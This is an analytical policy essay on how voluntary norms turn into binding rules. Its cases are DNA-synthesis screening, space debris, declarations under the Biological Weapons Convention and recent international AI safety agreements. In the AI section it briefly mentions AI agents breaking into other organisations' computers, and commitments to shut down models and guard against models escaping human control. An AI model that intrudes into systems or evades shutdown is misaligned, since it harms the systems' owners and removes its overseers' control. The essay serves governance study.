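Insurance has done little to strengthen voluntary norms in the fields discussed here, though it is attractive in theory because insurers have their own money at stake and don't need to wait for a legislature. Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and no such records exist for an engineered epidemic. Satellite owners do buy insurance, but mainly against the loss of their own satellites, while the debris those satellites leave behind mostly endangers satellites that belong to others.

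### Screening DNA orders, from a protocol to a federal rule

A company that screens an order for synthetic DNA compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes this procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away.

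In 2009 leading gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The protocol covered screening sequences and customers, keeping records, and when to alert the authorities. The US Department of Health and Human Services followed in November with a notice, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). Although the consortium moved first, Gammack describes its protocol as based on the government's guidance, so the companies presumably borrowed from that guidance when they updated the protocol in 2017.

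Over the next several years the norm became broader but no more binding. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set out baseline standards for suppliers and best practices for everyone else involved, including customers. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for producing synthetic genes that includes biosecurity screening. Companies could now ask suppliers to conform to an ISO standard, as they would for other quality requirements, but no law required them to ask.

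The first real pressure came through research grants. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024) recommended that suppliers screen their orders. The government had no statute that let it compel them to, so it placed a requirement on their customers instead. Recipients of federal money for life-science research had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

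Checks were weak because suppliers attested to their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics, for example, does so in its *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance*.

The framework's status then remained uncertain for eighteen months. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline by 15 months. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned that under a date set by the old text, suppliers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if these resemble nothing on a government list, from 13 October 2026. The government had promised instructions before that date but had not issued them by early October.

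### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an article based on a report in *Science*, describes it as the first requirement that federally funded researchers buy from approved suppliers. The 2024 framework already had a similar condition, so the larger change is that someone other than the supplier will now check the screening. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

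According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers under the new US policy. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will write the standards and test both the software and the suppliers.

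The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties resemble those in the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

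| Year | Text | Who must act | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Consortium protocol | Member companies, by their own choice | The companies | None in law |
| 2023 | HHS guidance | Nobody; addressed to suppliers and users | Nobody | None |
| 2024 | White House framework | Buyers with federal research money | Suppliers attest for themselves | Funding at risk |
| 2026 | National policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal research money | NIST | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, fraud liability |

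Many of the policy's limits follow from how the government chose to introduce it. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States, that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that screening does not stop people from obtaining a dangerous pathogen in other ways. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. NIST has much to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Because the policy is an executive act, a later president could also revise or withdraw it.

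### Market share and the suppliers outside

The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This old industry figure probably makes the scheme sound more protective than it is. Suppose five large companies make 80 per cent of synthetic genes and 45 small ones make the rest. If only the five screen their orders, the scheme covers 80 per cent of the market but 10 per cent of the companies. The share of companies matters more, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that does not screen orders.

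In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds biosecurity projects, set targets based on the number of companies. By 2030 they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The industry probably does not meet these targets yet, since a funder would have little reason to set them if it did. Researchers who have tested suppliers found that some filled orders they should have stopped.

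Suppliers outside the consortium also put its members at a competitive disadvantage. Gammack points out that a company that skips screening may win the order that a careful one delays or declines. He calls the present system "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it with a legal duty. He has a commercial interest in burdening less careful rivals, but his account of the incentives is convincing, and the government made the same point about unfair competition in the preamble to its policy.

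Public pressure works poorly in this market. Campaigners in most fields can publish a list of the companies that ignore a norm, but here criminals could use such a list to choose a supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore want public information to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Their caution is sensible, but it also makes it hard for customers, journalists and legislators to judge how well the voluntary system works. Confidential testing by a public body avoids some of this problem, if the body acts on what it finds.

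A statute would cover the private market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 under which the Commerce Department would require all gene-synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has its own bill, and California is considering a similar state law. Suppliers abroad that sell to Americans might then have to screen as well. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide more readily than diplomacy. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a small foreign company that sells only in its home market would not have this incentive.

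### Space debris, from guidelines to licences

Satellite operators have had a voluntary disposal norm for more than twenty years, and outsiders can partly check whether they follow it by tracking objects in orbit. Dead satellites and spent rocket stages can explode or collide, producing fragments that threaten other spacecraft. Atmospheric drag usually brings down an object at around 500 kilometres within several years, but one at 800 kilometres or more may stay up for over a century unless the operator saves enough fuel to lower its orbit. Disposal therefore costs operators money, because that fuel could have kept the satellite working longer.

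The first international guidelines on space debris came from a committee of space agencies that now has 13 members, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Europe. In 2002 the committee asked operators to remove spacecraft from low Earth orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) as soon as practicable after a mission ends, and within 25 years at most. In 2007 the UN turned the committee's work into seven short recommendations that every state could endorse. These include limiting the long-term presence of old objects in low orbit, but without the 25-year limit.

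National regulators put the figure into their rules. This was easier than in DNA synthesis, because a satellite operator already needs permission to launch and to use radio frequencies. States also had a reason to act, because space treaties make them responsible for what their companies do in orbit and they may have to pay for the damage. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite networks, has asked applicants for debris plans since 2004, three years before the UN adopted its text. France included disposal requirements in the technical rules under its 2008 space law.

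A regulator can punish a company for breaking a commitment in its licence. In 2023 the FCC fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite well short of the disposal orbit it had agreed to. The fine was small for a company of that size, but the UN guidelines alone would not have allowed one.

Some authorities have since gone beyond the international text. Advanced Television's *ESA* reports that the FCC cut the limit from 25 years to five for the networks it licenses. The European Space Agency (ESA) also adopted a five-year limit in 2023, and it requires that a retired object have less than a one in a thousand chance of colliding with anything larger than a centimetre before it re-enters. These requirements bind only ESA's own projects, though they affect the companies that build its spacecraft.

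### What ESA's compliance figures mean

ESA tracks compliance in its annual report on the space environment. Some figures in the latest edition (ESA, 2026) exclude objects that would have come down in time anyway. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest yearly rates over roughly the past decade, and the trend is mostly upward.

| Objects | Met the 25-year limit | Met the 5-year limit |
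|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit that needed a manoeuvre | 5 to 85% | 5 to 65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit that needed a manoeuvre | 45 to 90% | 30 to 80% |
| Satellites near geostationary orbit | 70 to 90% successfully disposed of | Does not apply |

The compliance rate changes greatly when objects that come down by themselves are left out. Between 86 and 99 per cent of the satellites under 1,000 kilograms that have retired since 2020, depending on size, were in orbits low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any action. Large constellations (fleets of satellites that work as one system) account for much of this because they often fly low. Only 57 per cent of satellites over 1,000 kilograms will come down within 25 years.

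Shaffer and Pollack, following Raustiala, distinguish compliance with a norm from the norm's effect on behaviour. A satellite that comes down by itself complies with the guideline, but the guideline may have had no effect, because the owner may have picked a low orbit to get a faster connection or a sharper image. Some owners probably did consider debris when they chose an orbit. Still, a headline compliance rate of 90 per cent is weak evidence of how many operators spent fuel or money because of the norm.

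The rates for satellites that needed a manoeuvre are better evidence, and they have risen a good deal. The share of rocket stages that operators steer into a controlled re-entry has also risen, from 10 to over 65 per cent in ten years. heise online's *ESA report warns of space debris and overcrowded orbit* gave similar results for rocket stages from the previous edition, with about 90 per cent meeting the 25-year limit and about 80 per cent the five-year one. But ESA links part of the improvement to the launch and retirement of large constellations. A few companies with many launches can raise the average even if other operators don't change their practices.

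ESA also warns that these are estimates, because it has to calculate how long an object will stay in orbit, and the result can change from one edition to the next. Compliance with some duties is hard to observe. An operator should empty the fuel tanks of a retired satellite so that it cannot explode, but from the ground this can look like an ordinary change of orbit.

An operator can comply fully with the 25-year limit and still add to the debris problem, because the limit dates from a time with far fewer satellites. Many operators aim for successful disposal in 90 per cent of cases, but ESA says this will not by itself reduce the amount of debris and wants a rate of nearly 100 per cent. If current trends in launches and behaviour continue, ESA expects the risk in low orbit 200 years from now to be four times its threshold for a sustainable environment.

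Debris is also a fairly easy test for a voluntary norm, because the harm is accidental and threatens the operator's own satellites too. The figures therefore show how far companies and agencies will voluntarily bear a cost for a shared benefit, but not whether guidelines restrain anyone who intends harm. In November 2021 Russia deliberately destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments, even though it had helped to adopt UN guidelines under which states should avoid such destruction.

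### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention legally bars its members from making biological weapons or, as a background paper by the United Nations (2025) notes, from helping anyone else make them. The treaty has no inspectors. As a substitute, members agreed in 1986 that every state should declare certain facilities and activities each year, such as high-containment laboratories, defence programmes against biological weapons, and vaccine factories. The declarations are meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

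These declarations are usually described as politically binding, but *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that members dispute even that. Before 2021, no more than half of the members submitted one in any year. Participation has since grown. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by the middle of August 2025. The treaty had 189 members then, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, now counts 190. After almost four decades, about three in five members submit the declarations that all of them agreed to submit.

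Fewer states publish their declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) than submit them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website, *BWC Confidence Building Measures* (2026), lets outsiders read a declaration only if the state that wrote it consents, and many do not. Nobody is responsible for analysing the declarations, and Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 people about the system, found doubts about whether they are complete and accurate.

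A missing declaration proves very little, because a small country with no relevant laboratories may lack an official with time to fill in the forms. A submitted declaration is also weak evidence that the state is complying with the treaty. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the forms don't contain enough detail to assess compliance.

More detailed forms would not solve this unless somebody checked the answers. Suppose that one member in twenty is breaking the treaty and that 60 per cent of the honest members submit a declaration. If 60 per cent of the violators also submit one, the chance that a submitting state is a violator is still one in twenty, and the other members have learned nothing from its declaration. If only 30 per cent of violators submitted, the chance would fall to about one in forty. Declarations are informative only to the extent that violators avoid making them or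 get caught lying in them, and a violator has little reason to avoid making one when nobody checks. The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s while it ran an enormous secret weapons programme, part of which Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration.

Filling in the forms has other uses. A government has to find out which relevant laboratories it has, and ministries that rarely speak to each other have to share information. Other states can ask about an entry that looks odd. If a state leaves out a facility that is later discovered, the omission is itself a reason for suspicion.

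Japan and others want to raise participation by letting states begin with the forms they can complete. Other proposals would ask for more information. Shorter forms would attract more states but provide less information, a trade-off similar to the one facing the Pall Mall organisers.

### Selection bias

In all three fields, selection bias makes it hard to judge a norm's effect by comparing those who follow it with those who do not. The actors who join a voluntary scheme may be the ones who would have behaved well without it, so the norm may not be the cause of the difference.

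In a hypothetical market of 100 DNA suppliers, 40 already screen 90 per cent of their orders, because their managers worry about misuse or their customers expect it. The other 60 screen 20 per cent. A consortium then publishes a screening protocol, and exactly those 40 suppliers join. A survey would find a gap of 70 percentage points between members and non-members, which would look like the protocol's effect even though the protocol changed nothing.

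The bias can also run the other way, because companies with a bad record may join a scheme to improve their image, as critics feared NSO Group would do in the Pall Mall Process. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found a similar pattern in their 2000 study of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme. Its members tended to pollute more than comparable firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no penalties at the time, and King and Lenox concluded that such schemes attract companies that want to hide poor performance.

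The same doubt applies to the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. States that already supervise their laboratories closely can fill in the forms with little effort, so a link between regular declarations and good national oversight would not show which came first. ESA removes part of the problem by excluding satellites that come down unaided, but the operators who perform manoeuvres may simply be more careful than the others.

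A rule imposed from outside is a better test because the people subject to it did not volunteer. Researchers could compare satellites under the FCC's five-year limit with similar satellites licensed elsewhere, before and after the change. ESA deliberately leaves ownership out of its report, so they would have to match satellites to owners themselves. Under the November 2026 policy, if NIST tests suppliers as planned and keeps comparable records, it could also see whether those that seek certification improve or were already good when they applied.

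### Does soft law prepare hard law or displace it?

Defenders of soft law argue that it helps prepare for legislation. Companies and officials try out a rule while mistakes still do little harm, and legislators later adopt what worked, as they have with some AI companies' safety pledges. Critics reply that a voluntary scheme displaces legislation, because politicians can point to it and move on to other issues. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described how this can happen in a 2000 paper. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so firms can regulate themselves just enough that their opponents no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

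If the first view is right, legal rules will probably borrow from the voluntary text, and the people that text covers will probably accept the rules fairly readily. If the second is right, the law will probably come late or never, and its opponents will probably cite the voluntary scheme as their reason for opposing it.

DNA screening fits the idea of preparation quite well. The 2009 protocol already contained the main duties of 2026: screening the sequence, checking the customer, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. Hopkins lists industry support for binding rules among the reasons screening has gained political momentum. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. A large supplier with a finished screening system would gain from a law that its smaller rivals could barely afford to follow.

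The timing fits less well with the idea that the voluntary protocol prepared the way for binding rules. The funding condition came 15 years after the protocol, independent checks took another two years, and there is still no federal statute. Perhaps legislators felt less urgency because the best-known companies were already screening. The move to firmer requirements may also owe more to outside events than to the protocol. 王 connects the new policy with growing concern that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to produce, and without that concern the voluntary arrangement might have continued for years.

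Space debris is a clear case of voluntary guidelines preparing the way for binding national rules. National regulators turned the 25-year limit in the international guidelines into a licence condition, and the United States tightened it. Internationally, no treaty on debris has followed in the 24 years since the first guidelines. The guidelines may have taken some pressure off governments to negotiate one, but there is little sign that the major space powers would have accepted a treaty anyway.

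Critics of voluntary norms could most easily cite the Biological Weapons Convention, under which declarations began as a stopgap and inspections have never followed. CBW Events notes that members have long disagreed about such voluntary transparency measures. Some consider them a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas that verification might later use.

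However, the declarations did not cause the closest attempt at verification to fail. Members spent years negotiating a protocol with inspections until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss real violations and could expose defence and commercial secrets, not that the declarations were good enough. Members still agree on little. At their December 2025 meeting, they failed to adopt a programme of work or even rules of procedure, and they approved their final report on the first of three planned days, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They are due to meet again in December 2026. Governments this divided would probably have no inspections even without the declarations.

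Binding law on biological weapons advanced by another route in 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution obliges all states to use domestic controls to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* (Novossiolova, Whitby and colleagues, 2021) also describes a move from hard law to soft. In 2016, members of the Biological Weapons Convention endorsed voluntary management standards and codes of conduct as ways of carrying out their treaty duties at home.

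Voluntary norms have paved the way for binding requirements most successfully where regulators or funders already controlled something people needed. Satellite operators needed licences and biologists needed grants, so officials could make following an existing norm a condition of receiving them. No one has comparable leverage over a state that fails to declare its laboratories. It is much harder to establish whether voluntary norms have displaced binding laws, because that concerns laws that legislators might have passed but didn't.

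Congress may soon provide a more direct test of whether a partial rule can hold back a broader one. NTI wants it to extend screening to every supplier early in the session that begins in January 2027. If opponents of the bills reply that the November policy, which covers only federally funded buyers, has already dealt with the problem, that policy will have helped to keep the rest of the market unregulated.

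## What international AI agreements have taken over

DNA screening took seventeen years to go from a protocol among companies to a federal purchasing rule with outside checks. The main international texts on AI are all less than eight years old and so far rely mostly on voluntary compliance.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, following talks they had begun in Hiroshima. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific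 panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. After AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, six companies signed a joint commitment with President Trump in September 2026, and a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration that November.

| Text | Content | Revision | Participants | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Five principles for those who build or run AI; five recommendations to governments | Report on their continued relevance within five years of the 2024 revision | OECD members, several other countries and the EU | An OECD committee monitors what governments do |
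| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Four values, ten principles, eleven areas of policy | No fixed date | UNESCO's member states | States report every four years |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Eleven actions for developers | "As necessary" | G7 governments as drafters; any developer may apply it | Companies may answer a public questionnaire |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies set their own risk thresholds | No date for the text; companies update their own frameworks | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Each company publishes a safety framework |
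| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Scientific assessment and debate; no rules of conduct | UN review of the parent agreement in the session that starts in September 2027 | 40 scientists; all UN members | The panel reports every year |
| White House commitments (September 2026) | Four layers of controls and audits | Regular company meetings, no date | Six companies and the US president | Internal and outside auditors report to a board committee |
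| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Common evaluation framework, duties for developers, information sharing | No date | Nine governments and nine companies | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format |

### Principles, codes and thresholds

Under the five OECD principles, AI should benefit people and the planet and respect human rights and democratic values. It should be transparent and safe, and the people who build or run it should answer for how it works. In 2024 governments added that someone should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's members went into more detail and were firmer in places, saying for instance that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Still, a government could endorse either text without changing much, as it could with the WHO's nine values.

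The Hiroshima code is more practical because it addresses developers. It asks them to test models before release and while they are in use, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect them from theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. It does not specify how much testing is enough.

The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule about when to stop. Each signatory agreed to set a threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would measure those risks. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold. The procedure is fairly exact, but each company sets its own threshold, so one could release a model that another would hold back without either breaking its commitments.

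AI soft law has adopted principle-based oversight almost completely but very little list-based control. None of these texts contains anything like the Wassenaar lists or the fifteen agents in the earlier American policy on dual-use research. Some name areas of concern, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no particular capability triggers oversight at every company.

### Promises to revise

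Among the older texts, only the OECD principles have been fully revised. The revision came after five years, about the interval the stem cell society uses, and after ChatGPT had brought general-purpose AI to the public. Governments had already updated the OECD's definition of an AI system in November 2023, a targeted change much like the society's 2025 update on embryo models.

The G7 governments called the Hiroshima code a living document and said they would review it when necessary. They can therefore act quickly, but because they set no review period like the WHO's, they can't be held to a deadline.

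The UN panel partly avoids the problem because its members write a new summary of the science every year, so their findings can stay current even if no government changes a rule. The resolution that created the panel calls these summaries "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it excludes military AI from the panel's work.

### Drafters and members

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the OECD principles, which 42 countries adopted in 2019. China, which is not an OECD member, was not one of them, but a month later it accepted G20 principles drawn from the OECD text.

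UNESCO started with a draft by 24 experts, held public consultations and won the support of all 193 members. The United States, which was not a member at the time, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

Seven governments and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code and later invited others to support it through a Friends Group. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the United Arab Emirates was invited in 2024 to join 49 other countries in the group. Most of these countries endorsed a text they had not negotiated. The Seoul signatories, by contrast, were companies, including China's Zhipu AI, that made commitments about their own conduct.

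The UN panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Every UN member state can take part in the Global Dialogue. It has the widest membership of these arrangements and requires the least of its participants, as the trade-off between membership and strength would predict.

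### A questionnaire for developers

The Hiroshima code has the most developed reporting procedure. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe their practices under seven headings, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers online. About twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring.

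Because all the companies answer the same questions, readers can compare the companies more easily than if each published a report in its own format. Nobody verifies the answers, just as nobody verifies the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. But all of the companies' answers are public, so journalists and competitors can point out what is missing.

The Seoul signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the next major summit, in February 2025. UNESCO's members report every four years, a long interval for AI. The UN panel can ask companies for information but cannot require them to provide it.

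### The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026

President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, many of them by video. The French and Dutch governments published the same text under different titles, as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This text is easy to confuse with the statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

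ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to combine company commitments in a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul. It is newer for several governments and several companies to sign one text that sets duties for both.

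The signatories first promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and testing methods. These would pay particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models that escape human control. An existing network of government AI testing bodies is to help make results comparable. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository, which might hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results.

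This is one of the more useful ideas in the declaration, but its value depends on who decides what is sensitive. A developer would have good reason to withhold a test result showing that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, so the repository could end up containing mostly reassuring results. As with tests of DNA suppliers, giving a public body confidential access would avoid some of this problem, but the signatories did not agree to any such access.

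Developers agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also agreed to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use that the public never sees. An outside inspector could check these mechanisms fairly easily by asking for a demonstration. Developers of openly available models, whose files anyone can download and modify, only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

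Other promises are weaker than they look. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that gives outsiders little access today could continue to do so. All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this commitment requires nothing in countries without such standards.

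Incident reporting, the third main subject, has the most cautious wording. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents the same way and quickly share information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments' one firm commitment on this subject is to offer employees and others a confidential way to report systemic risks without retaliation.

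The declaration has no deadline, no secretariat and no review date. It includes only some steps of the experimentalist cycle that De Burca and colleagues describe. The parties have set open-ended goals, left each participant to apply them and planned to publish some results, but they have not arranged for peers to review those results or for anyone to revise the text in response. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. In that respect it requires less than the Seoul commitments, which required each company to set a limit for itself.

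### Who signed in Paris and who stayed away

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil-society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had all taken part in the meeting. It omits, without explanation, the four civil-society groups and one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

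That leaves nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but the Dutch list appears to be the latest published, and there is no public sign that anyone has joined since.

The French and Dutch versions name verification as one of the areas where the signatories want immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. This small difference in wording has little practical effect, because no later passage sets out how anyone would verify a commitment.

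The main non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Nvidia, xAI, Amazon, Germany, Italy and the EU did not sign either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

Both of those countries joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of advanced AI. China also signed the Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Google and Meta signed voluntary commitments in Seoul. The absence of these countries and companies in November 2026 doesn't show that they reject voluntary commitments in general. Their reasons may have had as much to do with the host, the timing or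 the American government's position as with the content.

### The White House commitments of September 2026

Google and Meta signed a text in Washington on 29 September that press reports call by two names. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that Trump posted it on his social network as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence", while the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Accounts under both names describe the same text, with the same four layers of controls and the same six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

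The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitments at length. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that legislators might one day write these steps into law.

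Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

The first deadlines came two months later, when members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of the result. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced how it will put the internal controls into effect. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies agreed only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

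In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse, citing Semafor, calls the four deadlines binding but adds that any consequences for missing them are unknown. A deadline without a known consequence is not legally binding. The deadlines still improve on the September text, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor.

The auditor's value is hard to judge because the passages published in the press do not define independence or specify what an auditor must examine, and each company chooses its own auditor. For DNA screening, the same administration assigned NIST to test suppliers, but no comparable body examines the AI companies that signed the White House commitments.

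Existing law might give companies' safety pledges some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public pledge could in principle become the basis for such a case. Trump omitted the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. His task force later planned a coordination committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that does include it, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the self-regulatory approach but says that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

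Of the six companies that signed the Washington text, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris text. Both texts cover outside evaluation, but only the Paris text includes shutdown mechanisms and a public repository, and only the Washington text includes a board committee and dates, so a company can choose the set of promises that suits it better.

### Dumfries House and San Francisco

The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December 2026. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted the text over the next two months. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. They also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment.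 LaCasse says it is unclear whether they bind anyone. In content, they resemble the OECD's 2019 principles more than the texts signed in Washington and Paris.

In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on the security of AI supply chains. According to VOA (2026), they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks, and to protect the ports, energy supplies and networks that the industry needs. Unlike the Paris and Washington texts, which cover how developers behave, the declaration covers who may obtain the technology. Its aim is therefore close to Wassenaar's, but it has ten members, and neither Russia nor China can veto their actions.

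### Incident notification between the United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for each side to notify the other of serious incidents, to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis.

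By mid-November this mechanism was not yet working. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share methods for testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no agreement on notification. The White House had not released its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could eventually include AI. But no public evidence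 from the summit or since shows that they settled what counts as a notifiable incident, who must report it or how soon. Officials may have made progress in private.

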